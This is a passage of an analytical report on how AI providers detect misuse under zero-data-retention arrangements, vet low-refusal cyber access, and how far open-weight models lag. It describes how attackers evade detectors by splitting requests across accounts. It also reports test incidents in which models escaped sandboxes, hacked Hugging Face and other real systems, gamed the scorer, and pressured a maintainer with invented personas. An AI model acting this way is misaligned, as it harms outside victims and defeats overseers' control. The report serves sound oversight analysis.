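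Providers also lose sight of users who switch models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. One of Anthropic's cases involved a Chinese military researcher who ran a private model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defenses. OpenAI has found that China's covert online operations favor Chinese open-weight models run on local machines, where no provider can see the requests. A fall in reported misuse could therefore mean that safeguards are working or that attackers have moved to other models.

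Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period up to August, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that period, and the best-hidden misuse would take the longest to appear in a report.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they are notable and novel, not typical, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Both companies may be right, but some of what they publish serves their own interests. OpenAI's June report covered campaigns that attacked OpenAI and the construction of data centers, which it needs. Anthropic, which runs a trusted-access program, concludes from its biology cases that such programs are the only safe way to offer the strongest biology capabilities.

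Readers can check some of Anthropic's cases better than others. For influence operations, Anthropic lists websites and social media accounts that anyone can look up. For biology, it withholds the countries, institutions and most technical details to protect the scientists and avoid spreading dangerous information. Those are good reasons, but without the details the public has to rely on Anthropic's judgment in the area where a mistake could do the most harm.

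### Tests on single conversations

Unlike threat reports, controlled tests can measure how many malicious conversations a detector misses, because the testers know which ones are malicious. Google DeepMind's detector did worst on attacks that another model had disguised, missing 42% of them. If all 100 malicious conversations in the base-rate example were of this kind, it would catch 58 instead of 95.

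The disguised attacks are probably the best guide to how well providers recognize experienced attackers. In Anthropic's cases, people split up their work, gave false explanations and removed the names of weapons. One Iranian user was building malware to spy on people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the project into smaller pieces that looked like ordinary web development. This is only one case, and its results reflect refusals as well as detection, but they are consistent with the Google tests.

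In real cases, providers may also have evidence that these tests leave out. For example, a prompt alone doesn't show that the user's email address has appeared in a phishing campaign or that the account shares a connection with a banned one. A provider could therefore do better in practice than its detector does in a test. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes examining patterns of behavior instead of isolated exchanges.

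In other ways the tests are too easy. Someone has to label each test conversation as harmful or harmless, and some misuse can't be recognized from the text alone. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 real people, who had to pay to keep chatting after their free messages ran out. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every one that Anthropic sampled.

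A buyer for Russian defense customers was equally hard to spot. The buyer asked Claude for price inquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which honest purchasing departments also need routinely. In other messages from the same account, the buyer explained that the purpose was to get around European trade controls. A careful tester would have labeled most of the individual requests harmless and scored a detector as correct for doing the same.

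## Finding misuse spread over many sessions without reading customers' data

The Russian buyer's purpose was visible because one account contained both the routine requests and the messages that explained them. A more careful user would split them across sessions or accounts. A detector that classifies each exchange and then discards it would miss that user, no matter how accurate it is on single messages.

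Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Many honest security workers ask each of these questions, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

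Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* mentions a cruder case, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. A system that keeps no record of earlier prompts may block nearly all of them without detecting that the same user keeps trying. AI agents can also divide the work themselves. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which one agent handed attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

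### What a history of requests adds

The odds method used earlier for two successive checks also works for a series of requests. As an illustration, suppose the odds that a user is planning an attack start at 1 to 100,000, and the plan takes 20 requests, each of a kind that attackers make twice as often as honest users. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, each one doubles the odds.

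| What the detector can see | Odds multiplied by | Odds that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 2 | 1 to 50,000 |
| 5 requests, because the attacker uses four accounts | 32 | 1 to 3,125 |
| 10 requests, because the attack takes 60 days and the records last 30 | 1,024 | 1 to 98 |
| All 20 requests | about 1 million | 10 to 1 |

No provider would act on the first row, and most would act on the last. The middle rows show what an attacker gains from using more accounts or more time.

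The last row is too optimistic because requests from the same person are not independent. A penetration tester might make all 20 requests in an ordinary week, so after the first few, the rest add little evidence about intent. If the 20 requests provide only as much evidence as eight independent ones, the odds are about 1 to 390. A detector that combines evidence across sessions will therefore also accumulate evidence against honest security workers, unless the provider already knows who they are.

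A detector can miss misuse even when it has all the messages. Google DeepMind's detector for Gemini missed attacks that developed over several turns about three times as often as short ones, even though all the turns of each attack were in one conversation.

Memory also adds computing costs. For a user with 200 requests, a detector that reread the whole history whenever a new request arrived would do 20,100 readings, about 100 times as many as a detector that read each request once. Reviewing a 30-day history daily would mean reading each request about 30 times. A provider can save money by storing short summaries or by studying only accounts that already look suspicious, but the second method misses an attacker whose individual requests all look routine. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a detection rate or false-alarm rate when announcing its system for this problem.

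No system can detect behavior over time without keeping some record of it, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Zero data retention rules out the obvious method, which is storing the sessions themselves.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic had been reconsidering its retention rules since at least the spring of 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists an internal report, which staff completed and sent to leadership, on how changing data retention could improve its safeguards. On June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began storing all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days on every platform that offered them.

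Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention agreements, which now had to accept storage or use older models. Anthropic tried to reassure them by limiting access. Its staff could open a conversation only if a safety system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations in software that prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the records after 30 days unless it needed them for a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them.

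In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers and could seriously hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* summarizes objections from banks, hospitals, law firms and other businesses. These businesses mostly accepted monitoring, since many already watch their own staff for insider threats. But a company that adds another holder of sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Regulated firms also face rules on who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and even a carefully chosen Anthropic reviewer would not have the necessary clearance.

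Zero data retention protects these firms' clients, but it can also protect people with something to hide. For example, the platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude used a zero data retention service to conceal their work.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for looking across related interactions without giving its staff access to them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents the system as a way to keep zero retention available, and points out that some recent models had required customers to let the provider store sensitive content.

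*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's reading of OpenAI's technical guide, explains how the system still keeps records, but in the customer's own cloud storage. When a safety classifier or a sampling policy selects an interaction, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to that storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot unlock the record.

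Automated systems then look for patterns across the records. When they find one, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that wants to appeal or help with an investigation can choose to share the conversations.

The choice of which interactions to store could be a serious weakness. If every request in an attack looks routine, the classifier may refer none of them, and the only evidence will be the requests stored through sampling. At a sampling rate of 1%, an attack of 200 requests would leave two records on average, with a 13% chance of leaving none. A higher sampling rate or a classifier that refers requests more liberally would store more of the attack, but also more harmless conversations.

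OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention. After giving particular customers written notice, it can make a model available to them only under one of two stricter arrangements:

- **Private Retention** keeps encrypted records on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. People do not review them unless the law requires it.
- **Safety Retention** lets OpenAI store flagged content and have people read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

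Zero retention also has a legal exception. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them.

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on September 22, according to Convective. By late November OpenAI's documentation listed the system as an option for customers with approved retention controls and their own storage. It does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

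### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after consulting more than 100 customers. These included every US bank that regulators classify as important to the global financial system. A customer can choose any of three features: storing the records in its own cloud account, encrypting them with its own keys, and having only automated systems review them.

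Anthropic's monitor scans a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. It sends its findings directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," said Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

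Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, and later added Fable 5.2. This was a substantial concession, because the company had argued in June that checking requests one at a time could not catch the attacks that worried it most, and it now relied on such checks for some of its largest customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the arrangement to customers' internal business applications, with some exceptions for products built on Claude, and allows Anthropic to withdraw it if someone misuses a model. The risk may have been acceptable because a large bank is unlikely to plan a cyberattack, but an attacker with a bank's stolen key would also have benefited from zero retention.

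The new system entered public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported at the time, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Each alert is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. Customers can feed these cases into the software they already use to track security incidents.

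Pogorelec reports that the beta works through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, and that Microsoft support will follow. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment. Customers pay for the storage, with no added charge from Anthropic. For everyone else, 30-day retention remains the default on Fable 5.2.

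The table compares the main arrangements, assuming that a customer of Anthropic's new system has chosen all three features.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google for customers of their clouds | The customer's cloud account | The customer's cloud account |
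| Who holds the keys | The provider, with customer keys as an option for eligible organizations | The customer | The customer, if it turns on its own keys; OpenAI also has a key, which is not enough alone |
| What the automated system reads | Stored prompts and answers | A rolling window of prompts and answers | Prompts and answers that a classifier referred or a sampling policy selected |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline |
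| What the provider's staff learn | The content of seriously flagged conversations | No content; Anthropic's announcement does not specify what else | Category and severity |
| Who can act on it | Anthropic | The customer investigates | The customer investigates, and OpenAI can take enforcement action |

In August, Gogia said Anthropic and OpenAI differed over who should hold the evidence: Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. A month later, Anthropic had moved to OpenAI's position. It may even have gone further, since OpenAI explicitly says it receives a signal of its own.

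### When the customer is the culprit

Alerting the customer works well if someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer is the victim and has every reason to cancel the key quickly. It also works fairly well for a rogue employee, whom most companies would want to stop. But the company may prefer to dismiss the employee without telling the provider or the police. The employee could then use the same methods at another employer or from a personal account, and the provider would have learned nothing that helped it recognize them.

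The system fails if the company itself is responsible for the misuse. A French advertising agency ran one of the propaganda operations that Anthropic uncovered, and a Chinese company deceived people on its own dating apps. If only such a company received the alert, the culprits would learn that they had been detected, and perhaps which behavior to change. Both providers reduce this risk by deciding which organizations are eligible. Anthropic still normally requires its own staff to review flagged conversations in its cyber access program, where a wrongly trusted customer could do the most damage.

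OpenAI's separate signal helps because a dishonest customer can't suppress it. But it gives only a category and a severity, which is weak evidence for cutting off a bank with thousands of employees, especially when most alarms may be false. OpenAI therefore has to ask the customer for an explanation. An honest customer will often want to share the conversation to clear its name. Refusing to share it is weak evidence of misuse, because a guilty customer will refuse, but so will an honest law firm that has no right to share a client's documents.

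OpenAI could then move the customer to Safety Retention, which lets its reviewers read flagged content. The required written notice would give a customer who is misusing the model time to stop or switch to another one. Either response would still interrupt the misuse, but would make the people behind it harder to identify.

Storage creates a similar but smaller problem, because an insider with enough control over the company's cloud account could delete the records. OpenAI's index might show that some were missing, but it could not be used to restore them. Gogia notes in CBINEWS that zero retention has moved the burden of forensic work to the customer. Wells Fargo has a department for such work, but a small company that wants the same privacy may have nobody who can tell a real attack from a false alarm.

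### Campaigns that run through several customers

Suppose an attacker has API keys stolen from four companies and uses each company's key for five of the 20 requests in the earlier example. Each company's storage then holds a quarter of the evidence, encrypted with that company's own encryption keys. The odds of misuse for each account are 1 to 3,125, so none of the four monitors would raise an alarm.

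Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains in its announcement whether its system can link the parts of a misuse attempt split across sessions. Anthropic wants to correlate activity across time and accounts, but this might mean only accounts within one organization, since a large customer can have thousands. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts as a risk and promises to examine "related interactions", a term it does not define.

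OpenAI can at least compare the alerts it receives. Four customers with severe cyber alerts in the same week might be victims of one attacker. This comparison can reveal a campaign that triggers alerts at several customers, but not one that stays below the alert threshold at every customer.

Providers can also use information outside the conversations. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from account data, metadata and usage data, which it collects to run its services. Investigators have often connected accounts through details such as a shared email address, and they can still do so without reading any prompts. With stolen keys, though, the registration details belong to four unrelated, honest companies.

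A provider could extract a small fingerprint from each conversation, such as the address of the system under attack, and compare fingerprints across customers. This would find the split campaign, but information derived from confidential conversations would leave the customer's control, which is what the banks wanted to prevent. The provider could instead send descriptions of known campaigns to the monitor in every customer's environment and look for matches there. No content would have to leave, but this would find only campaigns that someone had already discovered.

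The 30-day rule is better suited to this problem because Anthropic can compare the records it holds from different customers. But the records of customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud are in those companies' environments, and no provider can see the part of a campaign that runs on a competitor's model.

### What outsiders can verify

The technical detail was not public when OpenAI previewed its system in August, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted, so outsiders had little to examine. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its data documentation now refers customers to one.

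A customer that controls the storage and the keys can verify part of the promise itself. Its audit log can show when the monitor opens a record, but not what the monitor does with the text afterward or whether it sends out only a category and a severity. Checking that requires knowing what software is running on the provider's machines.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses two technologies that could help. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a machine that the machine's operator cannot inspect. Remote attestation produces a signed statement identifying the software in that protected part, so a customer can check whether it matches an approved version. With both, customers could rely on something closer to a technical guarantee instead of a promise about staff behavior.

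But attestation shows only which version is running, so somebody still has to inspect that version and confirm that it doesn't leak conversations. Tetali lists software updates as a challenge, and misuse detectors probably need frequent updates because attackers keep changing their methods. If OpenAI published each version for inspection, attackers could practice against it. An independent auditor could inspect the software confidentially, but customers would then have to trust the auditor. Even a perfect audit would establish only that the system keeps conversations private, not that it detects attacks.

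OpenAI is now extending the technical approach to the model itself. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 25 the company announced a pilot in which prompts and answers stay encrypted while the model processes them in isolated hardware. If OpenAI cannot see a conversation at any stage, its safety checks must also run inside that hardware.

Tetali also lists appeals and incidents as challenges. After a serious attack, investigators will want to read the conversations that led to it. Under the new designs, only the customer can release them, and the copies in the customer's storage may expire after 30 days, possibly before anyone has discovered the attack.

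## Whether vetting keeps low-refusal models in the right hands

An access program can fail in four ways. It can approve an impostor who applies under a false name or for a company that exists only on paper. It can approve an honest person who later misuses the model. Someone can steal an approved user's access, or the user can lend or sell it. Finally, the model can attack something that nobody asked it to attack.

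Vetting works mainly against impostors. Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. For evidence about an organization, it prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The other three failures happen after approval, when these checks are already done. Outsiders can't tell how many impostors have got through, because a successful one looks like any other customer.

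### The outsiders who used Mythos Preview

The best-known case of a restricted model reaching the wrong people involves Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group started using the model on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced it and Project Glasswing. The group's members belonged to a private Discord channel that collects information about unreleased models. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped, and the group worked out where the model was hosted from what it knew of Anthropic's usual practices.

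The access lasted at least two weeks. Bloomberg published its story on April 21, after the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group had used the model continuously, still had access, and had not used it for cyberattacks. The members said their motive was curiosity.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems. When VKTR wrote about the case, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

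The group got in through a supplier, and customer vetting doesn't cover suppliers. It never applied to Glasswing, so the case is not evidence that Anthropic approved the wrong partner. Anthropic referred to "a report", which suggests that its own monitoring had not found the group first. If the group's requests were harmless, a monitor that checked only for dangerous ones would have detected little.

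David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him. If 3,000 people have access and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 95%. If each person's chance is 1 in 10,000, it is still about 26%. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but his only argument was that a random online group had done so.

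### Stolen customer credentials

When Anthropic announced its new monitoring system for businesses in September, it reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous few months. Some cases involved business customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials. Anthropic did not say how many, or whether any of the victims were in its access programs.

Theft of ordinary access is well established. The activist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys. Stealing a vetted customer's low-refusal access is an obvious next step, since the thief would get that access without being vetted. The theft would also be hard to notice because, as Help Net Security points out, each request made with a stolen key looks normal on its own.

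### What each security rule is for

OpenAI and Anthropic attach security rules to their programs mainly to guard against theft and sharing. The table lists the main rules, though neither company applies all of them to every user.

| Rule | What it is meant to stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | A thief with a stolen password, or a fake login page, since the key responds only to the real site | Malicious software on a computer where the user has already logged in |
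| Short-lived credentials | Long use of a key that someone copied from a laptop or a piece of code | An attack that finishes before the key expires |
| Address allowlist | Use of a stolen key from the thief's own network | A thief working from inside the customer's network |
| Cap on users | Access spreading to staff who don't need it | A dishonest member of the approved team |
| Background checks | Giving access to someone with a known history of crime or fraud | Someone with a clean record |
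| Ban on resale | One approved customer passing the model on to people nobody has vetted | A customer who breaks the ban secretly |

OpenAI began requiring hardware keys for all individual Daybreak accounts on September 1. The keys make it harder to lend access, because the borrower needs the physical key.

Anthropic limits API keys to seven days, so a key stolen at a random point in its life works for another three and a half days on average. The limit would have forced the activist to keep finding new keys, but it protects less well against a fast attack by AI agents. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents went from running code in one place to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Anthropic recommends replacing stored keys with a system in which software proves its identity and receives a temporary credential. Customers in the two higher tiers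 who use the developer console must turn API keys off altogether.

A cap on team size does little to prevent leaks if many teams have access. If each person has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a leak, a team of 75 has about a 7% chance of one, but a hundred such teams are almost certain to have at least one. The cap still helps after a leak, because investigators have 75 people to question instead of several thousand.

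All these rules apply to customers, so they would not have covered the contractor in April. Even an address allowlist might have failed, because requests from the contractor's environment could have come from an approved address.

### Watching people who are allowed to attack

Once a provider permits attack work, the content of a request stops being useful evidence of bad intent. Suppose that, among the general public, attackers ask for a working exploit 50 times as often as honest users do. One such request then makes the odds that the user is malicious 50 times higher. Approved penetration testers ask for exploits every day, so a malicious tester asks about as often as an honest one, and the request barely changes the odds.

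The provider has to rely on other signs, and the target is probably the most informative. Basic approval in Anthropic's program covers an organization's own systems and independent bug hunting that follows the software owner's rules. An attack on a hospital by a bank's internal team would therefore be a sign that something is wrong. A testing firm is harder to check because its targets change with every contract. Anthropic requires advance approval for internal teams' tests, but it doesn't learn from that approval which systems the teams will attack. Many companies also rent space from the same cloud providers, so a network address may not show whose system is being attacked.

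A customer could give the monitor a list of authorized targets before each job. This would help against a thief who doesn't know about the list, and against a model that acts on targets outside it. A dishonest customer could add a victim to the list, but that would leave a false written statement for investigators to find.

An unusual volume of requests can reveal a stolen key, for example if a five-person firm suddenly makes ten times as many as before. But legitimate use has become irregular too. In the Anthropic tests described below, single runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one tester could leave several running over a weekend.

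A login from a new country, unfamiliar tools, or a switch from testing websites to testing phones could mean that someone else is using the account, or that the firm has won a new client. Monitoring for such changes in behavior works better against people who steal accounts than against approved users who decide to cause harm, because an insider already works from the usual place with the usual tools and knows what normal activity looks like. For members of Anthropic's cyber program who have zero data retention, there is no earlier traffic to compare with new activity.

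OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use Codex's auto-review setting, in which another model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run. Auto-review can stop a destructive action no matter who requested it, but it is less likely to stop a careful criminal whose every step looks like part of a competent security test.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The fourth failure can happen even when the user is honest. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models had taken unauthorized action against outside systems or people during security tests.

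| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early Opus 4.6 and an internal research model | Mythos 5, with two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off and cyber refusals reduced | Classifiers off, safety training kept | Classifiers off |
| Internet access | Blocked, but the models broke out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
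| Result | Models broke into Hugging Face and used other people's accounts | Models broke into real organizations' systems | The most serious attempts failed |

The OpenAI case began with ExploitGym, the test of turning known flaws into working exploits. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents found a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages and used it to reach the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they used exposed user credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

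The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to score and began leaving notes for one another on the package server. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed in the notes.

The agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, according to an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had at first concluded that they wanted the test's solutions. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, some after recognizing in their reasoning that it was outside their task. The reviewers had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they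 delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their conclusions about motives are less certain than their counts.

OpenAI missed several warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the people on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 5, responders found that something had taken administrator control of the package server. They rebuilt the server, and security tests resumed on July 7, a day before the agents reached the internet again. Alarms about hacking are easy to dismiss when the assigned work is hacking, so someone monitoring penetration testers would face a similar problem.

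In a separate case, OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it left its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### The Anthropic and AISI incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found the three incidents described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, the prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake at the security company Irregular had left the connection open.

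Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, obtaining credentials and accessing several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed the attacks.

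Anthropic initially called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated the real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that explanation in September, after finding a fourth incident, involving the early version of Opus 4.6, and studying the first three in more depth. It now attributed the models' behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness.

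The strongest evidence comes from tests in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The revised account is more believable than the first, partly because it is less flattering to Anthropic's models.

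UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the testers deliberately allowed internet access. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions across ten of the runs: nine of the 43 that used Mythos 5 and one of the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the difference may overstate how much worse Mythos 5 generally behaves.

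That agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people online to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed only because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and it found no resulting real-world harm. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). But this was still a case of trusted access, because AISI is a government body that tests models for safety and no reasonable vetting process would have turned it away.

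### Whether fewer refusals played a part

The missing safeguards would probably have prevented most of the damage. OpenAI found that its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies ran these checks after the incidents, when they knew what to look for.

Reduced refusals are a poor explanation for why the models attacked outsiders. Anthropic's models had kept their safety training, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. In a later OpenAI experiment, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack out-of-scope systems when they ran with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses. Those conditions can greatly reduce such attacks even without a classifier.

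Training seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI found that its research model had earned rewards for cheating and for probing its surroundings, and had done more of both as training went on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly.

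A low-refusal model given to a vetted customer may therefore behave badly in the same ways, without the classifier that would have caught the results. The earlier break-even example does not include this harm.

Nobody involved in the incidents wanted to attack these victims, so the incidents are not evidence of human misuse and don't help estimate how many approved users abuse their access. The Mythos Preview case did involve unauthorized people, but as far as anyone has reported, the model did what they asked, so the case is not evidence of a model acting against its users' wishes.

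It is also uncertain how often models would behave this way for paying customers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many with impossible tasks and far more time than its products allow. AISI found no clear sign of similar behavior outside tests. But an approved penetration tester also works with the classifiers relaxed, often on the open internet and against difficult targets, so these tests are closer to that work than to ordinary use.

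Newer models appear safer, but not reliably safe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped using the research model and locked away its files. It tightened the isolation of its test machines and expanded automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It later trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within authorized targets.

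Monitors that read a model's reasoning can miss misbehavior. Anthropic tested similar monitors on its own incidents, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this behavior. Anthropic now uses such a system in its own tests, where it ends the run and alerts a person.

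Anthropic also asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. By default, tests run in a sealed environment without internet access. The prompt must list the permitted targets and actions, and a monitor with access to that list must be able to end the run. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still apply if someone misconfigures the network. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and a model may treat the real internet as fake.

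At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing similar rules for partners that use Mythos 5 in their own security work. Some of the testing rules will be hard to apply to that work. Under one rule, testers should confirm that a task has a solution before giving it to a model, because models facing impossible tasks are more likely to look elsewhere for a solution. A penetration tester can't confirm this in advance, because the client is paying to find out whether anyone can break in.

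## How long restricted access keeps attackers behind

Even if vetting worked perfectly, restricting a model would achieve little once attackers could get an equally capable one elsewhere, most likely an open-weight model. In August, Anthropic described early access to Mythos as a "window of time" in which defenders could find and fix flaws before similar models reached malicious users. How much this helps depends on how long the window lasts and how much defenders fix in that time.

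### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and the release of the earliest closed model that scored about as well. Epoch AI, a research organization, compares models on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* report each institute's own tests of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. *How far behind are open models?* measures how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores on 17 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a later cybersecurity estimate, based on GLM-5.2's successor.

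| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Overall ability on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| The same analysis | Overall ability on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
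| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a real company might have.

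AISI estimated that the lag in cybersecurity was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it had narrowed by July. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't show further narrowing, but AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so it is hard to tell whether the lag is now growing or shrinking.

Private benchmarks probably give a better estimate of overall ability, because developers can tune a model to do well on public ones. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

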